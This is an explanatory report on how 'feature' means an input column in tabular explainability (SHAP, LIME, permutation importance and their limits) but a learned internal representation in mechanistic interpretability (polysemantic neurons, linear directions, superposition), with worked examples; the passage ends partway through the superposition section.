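# The two meanings of "feature" in tabular explainability and mechanistic interpretability

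## What does each field call a feature?

In tabular explainability, a feature is an input to the model, usually a column in a table. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally, a feature is something the network has learned to represent. Suppose a neural network predicts how many bicycles a city's hire scheme will rent out on a given day from twelve recorded facts, such as the temperature, wind speed, season and day of the week. A data scientist who works with tables would say the model has twelve features. A mechanistic interpretability researcher would instead count what the network represents internally, perhaps including the difference between a commuting day and a leisure day. The network may have learned five such features or fifty, and nobody can tell how many from the table.

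Some papers now use "feature" in both senses. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), which introduces a neural network called XNNTab, uses the word for a table's categorical, ordinal and continuous inputs, and a few lines later for the entries of a dictionary that part of the network learns. These entries are not columns of the table, so a reader who applies the first meaning to them will misunderstand the second passage.

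### The column of a table

Explanation methods for tables are mostly used in supervised learning, where a model learns from cases with known outcomes. Each row describes one case, here one day, and each column records one quantity. One column holds the target, the quantity to predict, and the others serve as inputs. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions are close to the known targets. The trained model is a fixed function that takes the inputs of a new row and returns a prediction.

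In tabular explainability, a feature is an input column. Google's introductory material for developers defines a feature as an input variable, the x in simple linear regression, and adds that a project may use a single feature or millions. Its example is a spam detector, whose features could include the words of an email, the sender's address, the time of day and whether the email contains the phrase "one weird trick". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2025), a widely used guide, concentrates on methods that relate features to predictions for any type of model. The bicycle example above is based on its chapter *Data and Models*, which lists the columns of a dataset of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The columns include weather and seasonal information, and the rental count is the target.

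In tabular explainability, a feature is a named column that people choose before training begins. The methods also rely on the name meaning something to the reader, as "temperature" does. A column headed "risk score 4", which another company computed with a secret formula, is still a feature in this sense, but it explains very little.

Even for tabular data, "feature" has never had one settled meaning. *Glossary of Terms* (Kohavi and Provost, 1998) lists it with "attribute", "field" and "variable" as names for a quantity that describes an example. The same entry also gives a narrower meaning, an attribute together with its value, so that colour is an attribute and "colour is blue" is a feature of one example. Kohavi and Provost note that some authors treat "feature" and "attribute" as synonyms, as Google also does. The choice of definition affects the count. A colour column with three possible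 values is one attribute but allows three features in the narrow sense. Splitting it into three yes-or-no columns adds two attributes to the table but leaves the set of narrow-sense features unchanged. A data scientist who hears "twelve features" may therefore still need to ask whether the speaker counted the columns before or after splitting them.

### Activations and directions

A neural network computes its prediction in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and outputs a new list. The list a layer outputs for a given input is the layer's activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. The number at that position is also called the neuron's activation.

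Most work in mechanistic interpretability concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token. Every layer then adds something to that list. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token i at layer l as

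h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h is the running representation of the token, a is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and f is the output of the feed-forward step, which processes each token's representation separately. After the last layer the model turns the representation of the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

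A language model's input has no equivalent of a table's temperature column, because a position in a text has no fixed meaning. The seventh token may be "bank" in one text and a comma in the next. If the model represents whether a text is in French, it has to do so in its activations.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually look for a feature as a direction. A layer that computes d numbers places each input at a point in a space of d dimensions. That list of numbers is the input's activation, and a direction is a vector in the same space. Researchers measure how far an activation points along a direction of length one by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a layer with two neurons, for example, the activation (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (−4, 3) scores −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. If the direction stood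 for "this text is in French", a researcher would read the first text as French and the second as showing no sign of it. The direction draws on both neurons, and a researcher who looked only at the second could be misled, because it is more active for the text that scores zero.

### Competing definitions inside mechanistic interpretability

Researchers who study activations have not agreed on what a feature is. Rai and colleagues define it as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. They suggest that a model given the token "dog" may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

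In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) call the notion of a feature "central yet elusive". They define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and do not require that people be able to understand them. They argue that a network may rely on patterns that mean nothing to people, and cite adversarial examples, in which an imperceptible change to an image makes a classifier give a wrong answer. On one interpretation, the classifier has learned features that are useful to it but uninformative to people.

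Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, tie a feature to a concept, a reusable unit of information such as "a dog" or "words of praise". The feature is a geometric structure in activation space, for example a direction. Its activation must predict the presence or expression of the concept, and it must be causally relevant to the concept, so that strengthening or suppressing the structure changes the associated behaviour. They caution that finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that this direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

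*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, gives the most minimal definition. It defines a feature as any subspace of the representation space, such as a line through the origin, a plane through the origin, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Showing that a given subspace means anything requires separate evidence.

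The differences between these definitions matter when describing a result. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, and it can tell with high accuracy whether a sentence is in the past tense. This nearly meets Rai and colleagues' definition, since people understand the property and the activations appear to encode it. Barez and colleagues would also require the model's behavior to change when someone suppresses the structure the probe found. This is a serious extra requirement, because Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy in extracting a property does not correlate with the property's importance for the model's task. Under the subspace definition, calling the structure a feature adds nothing to the result, because it was already a feature before anyone trained the probe, as was every other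 subspace. Bereska and Gavves would need to know whether "past tense" breaks down into simpler parts, which is hard to establish because failing to find them may only mean that nobody has looked in the right way.

Of the four definitions, Barez and colleagues' seems the safest for a newcomer because it comes with an experiment that can fail. However, it is unclear whether the definition covers a pattern that a network uses but no person can describe. They use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, yet they allow that some concepts have no natural human description.

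In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues collect the objects to which researchers in the field have attached the word:

- single neurons, the usual candidates in early work, which lost ground as researchers found that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts;
- linear directions in activation space, along which activations vary with some property of interest;
- elements of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries out of a large stock (they call this the dominant current usage);
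- nodes of a circuit, which is a part of the network that researchers have found to be causally involved in a particular behaviour.

They write that all four are internal units on which a researcher can intervene. They attribute the variety to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network, rather than to mere carelessness. The number in the sentence about twelve features therefore depends on which unit the researcher counts. Counting neurons gives the width of the layer, counting dictionary elements gives whatever size the researcher chose for the dictionary, and the number of circuit nodes depends on the behaviour under study. Directions have no natural count until somebody says which of them matter.

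### Four things that share the name

Lewis Smith drew different distinctions in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, a short post on behalf of DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He observed that interpretability researchers use the word for three things: an attribute of the input, such as a text's being in English; the pattern of activity with which a network represents that attribute; and an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which they hope will match such a pattern. A researcher can use all three senses in one sentence, reporting that a network stores features of its input as linear features and that feature 3242 of the autoencoder recovers them.

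Smith also objects that calling a dictionary element a feature assumes that it matches something the network uses, which researchers ought to check. Using numbers as an example, he asks whether a network has any localised representation of them and, if so, what form it takes, how many dimensions it occupies and where in the model it sits. Whether a particular autoencoder contains an element that describes that representation well is a separate question. A network might represent numbers clearly even though the autoencoder has no such element. Smith would therefore keep "feature" for the attribute and for the network's representation of it, and call the dictionary element a latent.

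The column is a fourth thing, which his post leaves out because a language model has no columns. It is closest to the attribute of the input, but an attribute is a fact about the case whether or not anybody wrote it down, while a column exists only because somebody did. In the bicycle example, suppose the table has one column for temperature and another for the day of the week. Some days are both warm and on a weekend, though no column records that combination. A network trained on the table might represent it anyway, so that the activations for warm weekend days lie further along some direction in a hidden layer (one between input and output). A researcher who then fits a sparse autoencoder to that layer might find an element that becomes active on just those days.

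In that story every step works, but each can fail independently. A street festival may have doubled a day's rentals when the table has no column for festivals. The network may never form a direction for warm weekends if it can predict well enough by adding a temperature effect to a weekend effect. The autoencoder may miss a direction that exists in the network, or produce an element that corresponds to nothing in the network's computation. The trained model may also ignore a column in the table.

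From here on, we use a separate name for each of the four meanings. A *column* is a named input variable of a table. A *property of the input* is a fact about an input, whether or not it is recorded. A *learned feature* is something a network represents internally and can use in its computation, and is often modelled as a direction. A *latent* is one element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It may correspond to a learned feature, but finding a latent doesn't prove that the network has one. We use "feature" on its own only when discussing how others use the word.

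### How one word came to serve both fields

Researchers probably began to use "feature" for things inside the network because networks took over the work of making features. For a long time the people who built a model also prepared its inputs by hand. Molnar, in *Learned Features*, describes an image classifier that uses a support vector machine, an older kind of model. It works badly on raw pixels, so the engineer computes better inputs from the image's colours and frequencies and from edge detectors. A convolutional network takes the raw pixels and learns its own features, which become more complex in each successive layer. The history that Barez and colleagues give fits this account. Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn representations of concepts spread over many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus developed ways to visualise what the image network AlexNet had learned, and found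 edges in the early layers and more elaborate patterns in the deeper ones. Training had produced the kind of edge detector that engineers used to supply, and it was natural to keep calling it a feature. Olah and colleagues then built a research programme on the idea, describing networks in 2020 as features joined together by understandable algorithms, and others applied the vocabulary to language models. By then features were less closely tied to the input. Bereska and Gavves remark that traditional machine learning takes features to be attributes derived directly from the input data, whereas a system that reasons with abstractions may form internal features that do not mirror its input. People who work with tables had no reason to change their usage, because their inputs still came with headings.

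### Columns and learned features compared

The practical differences between a column and a learned feature come down to who made it and what a researcher can get hold of.

| | Column | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The people who collect and prepare the data | Nobody directly: training produces it, and researchers choose only the method of looking for it |
| When | Before training | It forms during training, and researchers identify it afterwards, if at all |
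| How many there are | An exact number, which anyone can count in the prepared table | Unknown, and possibly more than the layer has dimensions; the size of an autoencoder's dictionary counts latents |
| Where the name comes from | The table's heading, which is older than the model | A description that a person or a language model writes after seeing which inputs activate it |
| What a researcher can change to test it | The value in the row, before running the model again | The activation, by strengthening or suppressing the learned feature partway through the computation |

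## How do importance scores such as SHAP use the named columns of a table?

Most explanation methods for tables change or hide the values in some columns of a row, run the trained model again, and record how the output changes. They then condense the results into an importance score for each column. The best-known scores are SHAP values, which use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

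### The Shapley formula

Shapley considered a game in which players cooperate and receive a joint payout. To apply his formula to a prediction, a data scientist has to decide what each part of the game stands for.

- The *players* are the columns, or more exactly the values they hold in the row under study. (With a language model, the players are often tokens.)
- A *coalition* is a set of columns whose values count as known. It may contain all the columns, some of them or none.
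- The *value of a coalition* S, written v(S), is the model's output when only the columns in S are present.
- The *baseline* is v(∅), the value of the empty coalition, which is the output when every column is absent.

With p columns, column j receives the score

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in output when j joins S. The first bracket is a weight, in which |S| is the number of columns in S and "!" is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). If the columns join one at a time in a random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the columns in S have joined when j's turn comes. The score is therefore j's average contribution over all possible orders, and lecture slides titled *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)* give it in that form too.

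*Shapley Values*, a chapter of Molnar's guide, lists four properties that, together, only this division has. The scores add up to the difference between the row's output and the baseline (efficiency). Two columns that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal scores (symmetry). A column that never changes a coalition's value receives zero (dummy). When two games are added, their scores add too (additivity), which lets a data scientist explain a forest of decision trees one tree at a time.

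Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They observed that six existing methods all describe a prediction as a baseline plus one number per input. They showed that only Shapley values satisfy a particular set of requirements for explanations of this form. One requirement is consistency, which means that a column's score must not fall if the model changes so that the column contributes at least as much as before when added to any subset of the other columns.

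### A loan-risk score by hand

Suppose a model rates the risk of a loan from two yes/no columns, late payments (x1) and high debt (x2). It outputs 10 for an applicant with neither, 30 for late payments only, 20 for high debt only, and 70 for both. We want to explain the score of 70. If we make a column absent by setting it to "no", the four outputs are the values of the four coalitions, or sets of present columns. The two columns can join a coalition in two orders.

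| Order of joining | Late payments adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, then high debt | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| High debt, then late payments | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

Late payments receives 35 points and high debt receives 25, which add up to the 60 points above the baseline of 10. The formula gives the same score for late payments. With two columns, both weights are ½, so φ(1) = ½(30 − 10) + ½(70 − 20) = 35.

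Late payments alone adds 20 points, and high debt alone adds 10. The other 30 appear only when the applicant has both, and the formula splits them evenly, 15 to each column. The scores do not reveal this interaction, because a model that simply added 35 for late payments and 25 for high debt would give this applicant the same scores. If the applicant paid off the debt, the output would fall by 40, from 70 to 30, even though high debt's score is only 25. The calculation uses only the four outputs, so any model with those outputs would get the same scores, whatever its hidden units.

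The scores depend on the choice of baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the version above, in which an absent column takes its value from one reference row, Baseline Shapley. A lender might prefer to compare the applicant with the whole population. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 32.5, and the scores become 21.25 and 16.25, even though the model and the applicant are the same. In an example from Molnar's chapter, a model gives a male Adelie penguin a low probability of being female. Body weight becomes the main reason for the low probability when the penguin is compared with other Adelie penguins rather than with all species.

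Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness proof often cited in favour of SHAP establishes much less than it seems to. Shapley's division is unique once every coalition of columns has a fixed value, but each way of making a column absent fixes those values differently, so the scores can differ too.

Exact calculation soon takes a lot of computation, because every extra column doubles the number of coalitions. Twelve columns give 4,096 coalitions. Software therefore usually samples orders at random and fills in absent columns with values from randomly chosen rows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that ensembles of decision trees are an exception, because TreeSHAP computes their scores exactly in a reasonable time.

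### Permutation importance, partial dependence and LIME

Permutation importance gives each column one number for a whole dataset. The data scientist shuffles the column's values among the rows, without changing the other columns or the model, and measures how much the prediction error rises. In an example with four loan applicants, one of each kind, the true risks equal the model's outputs, so the error starts at zero. On average, shuffling late payments raises the mean squared error to 725, and shuffling high debt raises it to 425. Unlike SHAP, the method requires the true outcomes. For a linear model fitted by least squares, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives the expected rise in total squared error as 2β²Σ(x − x̄)², where β is the column's coefficient, x runs over the column's values and x̄ is their mean. A column therefore scores highly if its coefficient is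 large or its values vary widely.

Partial dependence sets a column to the same value in every row, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values of the column to produce a curve. Silva (2025), in *Black-box Model Interpretation*, teaches it alongside LIME and SHAP using the bicycle data, where such a curve could plot average predicted rentals against temperature. For the four loan applicants, the curve for late payments has only two points, 15 for "no" and 50 for "yes". The rise of 35 is the average of a rise of 20 for people with low debt and 50 for people with high debt, but the curve would look the same if the rise were 35 for everyone.

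*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a linear model that approximates the original model near that input. LIME creates many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the input. It limits the number of nonzero coefficients, so the user sees a short list of items with positive or negative weights. In one example, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, while the absence of fatigue counts against it.

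Ribeiro and colleagues separated the model's inputs from an "interpretable representation", which people see in the explanation. A text classifier may take in word embeddings, lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while LIME's explanation uses the presence or absence of words. For images, it uses patches of similar pixels. Such explanations can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

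Researchers choose the interpretable representation so that readers can understand it, and the network may not have learned a feature that matches any item in it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no selection of image patches can explain. People often skip this distinction with tables because the columns seem to be both the model's input and terms the reader understands.

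### When the list of columns changes

All these methods start with a fixed list of columns, a meaning for each column, and a way to remove a column or replace its value.

The list of columns can affect the scores even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose the lender replaces the high-debt column with two, one for high card debt and one for high mortgage debt, and the model treats debt as high if either is "yes". Every applicant receives the same output as before. But for an applicant with "yes" in all three columns, the score for late payments rises from 35 to 40, and the two debt columns score 10 each, or 20 together instead of 25. The three columns can join in six orders. In four of them, late payments joins after at least one debt column and adds 50 points rather than 20.

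This follows from treating columns as players, not from an arithmetic error. But a statement such as "late payments matter twice as much as debt" depends on how someone laid out the table, and a reader who sees only a bar chart of scores cannot tell that it does.

### Columns that nobody can interpret

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, concluded from projects in five fields that a model is only as interpretable as its columns. In one project, they worked with social workers who screened reports of possible child abuse. The model was a linear regression that used more than 400 hand-made columns to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. Both the model and its columns were easy to interpret by the usual standards, but when the researchers showed the screeners how much each column contributed to the score, most of the confusion and distrust came from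 the columns.

Some of the wording was confusing, and screeners had to work out what "role of child is sibling is FALSE" meant. In other cases they understood the words but not the connection with risk. One expert could not imagine why two parents with missing dates of birth should make a case look safer. An accurate SHAP value for that column would not have explained why a gap in the records should predict anything.

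Zytek and colleagues split "interpretable" into several properties. A *readable* column avoids unfamiliar codes, such as "x12". An *understandable* one refers to a quantity that people can reason about, so "age" may qualify but the logarithm of humidity does not. A *meaningful* one is plausibly related to the target. Other users need to trace a column back to the raw data or recompute it. For example, an average heart rate in surgeons' records may be less informative to a doctor than the original signal. In their example of predicting a car's top speed, x12 is useful to the model but has none of these properties.

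Zytek and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, changing columns back before showing them to people. For example, data scientists often split a category into yes/no columns because the model requires numbers, and the explanation would then restore the original category. But adding up the Shapley scores of the parts need not give the score that the whole column would have received, as the split debt column showed (20 against 25).

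The evidence comes mainly from the researchers' own projects, so it does not establish how common these problems are. Of the 106 papers they reviewed that mention interpretable features, only 30 defined or measured interpretability even briefly, and just one measured it directly with users. The same careful search for "interpretable features" returned 23 papers on interpreting what neural networks learn internally, where "feature" has its other meaning.

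### Making a column absent when columns are correlated

A trained model normally requires a value in every column, so an "absent" column is filled with substitute values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each distribution that supplies the substitutes. The choice of distribution matters most when columns are correlated, as they often are in real tables. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of credit scoring, where age, time with an employer or as a customer, and account balance are correlated.

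The *marginal* version of SHAP, also called interventional, keeps the known values and fills the other columns with values from the whole table. The *conditional* version, also called observational, fills them only with values that are plausible given the known ones. If the known season is winter, the marginal version may fill in a July temperature, while the conditional version will use a winter temperature.

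In the original two-column loan model, if half of all applicants have both late payments and high debt and the other half have neither, the average output is 40. For an applicant with both, the marginal scores are 17.5 for late payments and 12.5 for high debt. These scores depend on the outputs 30 and 20, which the model would give to applicants with only one of the two problems, though no such applicants exist. The conditional version doesn't use those outputs. It gives each column 15, because the value of either column determines the value of the other.

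Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an extreme example of this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Their model returns x1 and ignores x2, but in the data the two yes/no columns always agree and take each value half the time. For a row in which both equal 1, the conditional version gives the unused column, x2, a score of ¼, while the marginal version gives it zero.

They concluded that the marginal version is correct. They distinguished an attribute of a real object from the value that a program receives, or, in this report's terms, a property of the input from a column. A person's debts and late payments may share a cause, so learning about one tells us about the other. But a researcher can set one of the program's inputs and leave the rest alone, and the marginal version measures the effect of doing so.

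Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but to compute it they assumed that the columns were independent, which in practice produced the marginal version. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argued that this assumption "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and developed better approximations to the conditional scores. Janzing and colleagues thought such improvements were a mistake because the marginal version, which had been treated as an approximation, was the right quantity to compute.

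Sundararajan and Najmi tested the conditional version on a table of 442 diabetes patients with ten columns. Their linear model used only three of the columns, yet the other seven also received non-zero scores. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten columns received identical scores, because no two patients shared an exact value any more and any one column identified the patient and therefore the prediction. Smoothing the data reduces the problem, but it is unclear how much smoothing to apply.

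*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argued that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the purpose. They trained a model of loan defaults and let each hypothetical applicant set columns to their average values, starting with the highest-scoring one. Following the marginal scores lowered the predicted risk of default much further than following the conditional scores. This was almost guaranteed because the model was linear in the log odds, so setting a column to its average lowered the log odds by exactly that column's marginal score.

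Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the true 40. A biologist looking for genes to test may well want scores that give credit to a correlated gene the model left out, whereas a rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model uses.

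Spreading credit this way can help or mislead someone checking a model for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, and the conditional scores still gave that column credit because it correlates with others. They suggest that this could reveal when a model relies indirectly on an excluded attribute. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor will wrongly conclude that the model uses the column directly. I find the marginal version easier to defend as a default for explaining a model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends it, with the conditional version as a supplement where the correlation is structural and meaningful.

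The marginal version still runs the model on unrealistic rows, where it had little or no training data. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column regardless of its relation to the others, has the same problem, as does partial dependence. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three alternatives that reduce or remove this extrapolation, including a restricted design for curves similar to partial dependence.

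Correlation also makes rankings unstable. If two columns carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and a rerun with a different random seed may produce one that relies mainly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that no ranking from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once when columns are collinear, meaning that they are close to linear combinations of one another. Each SHAP ranking may still be accurate for its own model, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the data.

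Another response is to score correlated columns as a group, which requires someone to decide which columns belong together. Aas and colleagues proposed a way to combine individual scores into group scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for grouped scores.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

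Shapley scores can mislead even when the columns are independent and everyone agrees on the baseline. For example, another lender's model might output 0 for an applicant with neither high debt nor late payments, 40 for one with high debt alone, and 30 for anyone with late payments, whatever their debt. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 25. For an applicant with both problems, late payments gets a score of 0 and high debt gets 5. Yet changing the late-payments answer would raise this applicant's output from 30 to 40, and changing the debt answer would have no effect.

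*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist, including pairs in which a relevant input scores zero and an irrelevant one does not. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models with real-valued outputs. Debt is irrelevant in this sense in the lender's model because it cannot affect the output once we know about the late payments. In SHAP's defense, the score compares this applicant with a population in which debt often does matter, but people who read an importance chart may instead want to know whether debt can affect this applicant's result. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly argues that the game behind Shapley values does not match what people use those values for.

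Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (published in PNAS in 2024). They asked whether a user can infer from a score how the output would respond to a small change in one input of the current row, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk. Their theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input.

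The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single column, such as income. Its score must equal the model's output for this applicant minus the model's average output. Suppose one model's output rises with income near the applicant's own income, and another's falls. We can change each model only at distant incomes until its average output equals its output for this applicant. Income then scores zero in both models, although their outputs move in opposite directions near the applicant's income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, any local behaviour can occur with any score.

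They express the consequence in terms of a test that uses the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour in question when the model has it, and its specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model lacks it, in both cases for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignored the scores and answered "yes" 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. No test based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

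This is a worst-case result, and the scores might work better on real models. The researchers therefore trained ten small networks on each of five standard tables, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and ten on each of three image datasets. They varied numerical inputs around 20 test examples to see how the models' outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tables, though not reliably. The evidence is fairly strong for these two kinds of question, but the experiments did not cover other uses of the scores.

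The theorem means that users cannot, in general, read a positive score as "more of this would raise the output" or a zero as "this makes no difference". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the measured benefit to survival. The loan scores of 35 and 25 are still a correct division of 60 points. Linear models are exempt from the theorem because their scores do reveal the effect of a change. The theorem as stated also requires an input that varies continuously near the row, so it does not apply directly to yes/no columns, although the lender example above shows that the same misreading is possible with them. A user who knows enough about a model to exclude the awkward cases may also do better than guessing.

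They recommend stating the practical question first and then testing it by running the model on altered inputs. One example has ten inputs and a known limit on how steeply the output can change. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. For the two-column loan model, four runs are enough to answer every possible question about its outputs.

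## Why can learned features not be read off a transformer's neurons?

A transformer layer outputs numbers in fixed positions, much as a row of a table does. If each neuron represented one feature, as each column of a table does, a researcher could label a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common.

Features can be read off some neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curved edges in one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. When they rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports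 a similarly readable neuron in a language model, in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many other neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to activate the neuron, they saw whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle visual property shared by all three. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. This neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text, so no sensible column heading would describe it.

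Neurons that respond to more than one pattern are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorted each neuron's activations into separate meanings before describing them. The resulting descriptions matched the neurons' activity significantly better than descriptions written in one pass.

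In language models, many neurons seem to have one clear meaning at their strongest activations but respond more weakly to other things, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out. A reader who fills in each neuron's heading by looking only at its strongest activations would therefore often choose a tidy heading that is wrong. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between layers harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

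### The linear representation hypothesis

If neurons are the wrong place to look, the usual alternative is directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents properties of its input as directions in activation space. Suppose that n properties are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and that the network has a direction for each, W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ. The activation is then

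h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

A neuron has a single meaning in the special case where one of these directions runs along one axis, as (1, 0) does in a layer of two neurons. The step from strengths to activation has to be linear, but the strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways.

Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect networks to represent properties as directions. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds the results, and the same calculation measures how far an activation points along a direction. The next layer can therefore extract a property represented this way in one step, whereas most other arrangements would take several layers to decode.

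The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result close to the embedding of "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that with one set of embeddings, GloVe, this arithmetic solved 75% of the analogies in some tests but fewer than 30% in a larger collection.

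### More directions than dimensions

If all the directions had to be at right angles, a layer of 512 neurons would have room for only 512 learned features. Superposition removes that limit by letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a toy model that squeezes a list x of n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to recover x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

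Each number in x stands for one property of the input, and W holds one direction for each property. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far the activation points along each direction. The vector b holds adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close as possible to x, with larger penalties for errors on the more important properties. Each property is absent (zero) with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

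The main finding of "Toy Models of Superposition" is that sparsity determines whether superposition appears. In one experiment, a model had two dimensions in which to store five properties. When every property was always present in the training inputs, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five along directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more properties than it had dimensions, however sparse the inputs were.

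The ReLU matters because it reduces interference between properties. If the directions for two properties are not at right angles, the presence of one also changes the output for the other. When only one property is present and this change is negative, the ReLU removes it, so the overlap causes no error. Errors come from inputs with several properties present at once, which are rare when the properties are sparse. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar models on 1,000 properties. Most directions ended up with a length close to either one or zero, and the more frequent properties tended to have longer directions.

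### Three properties in two dimensions

The smallest triangular arrangement is easy to check by hand. Take three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and the dot product of any two different directions is −½. With b = 0, the output for a property is therefore its own value minus half the sum of the other two, or zero if that result is negative.

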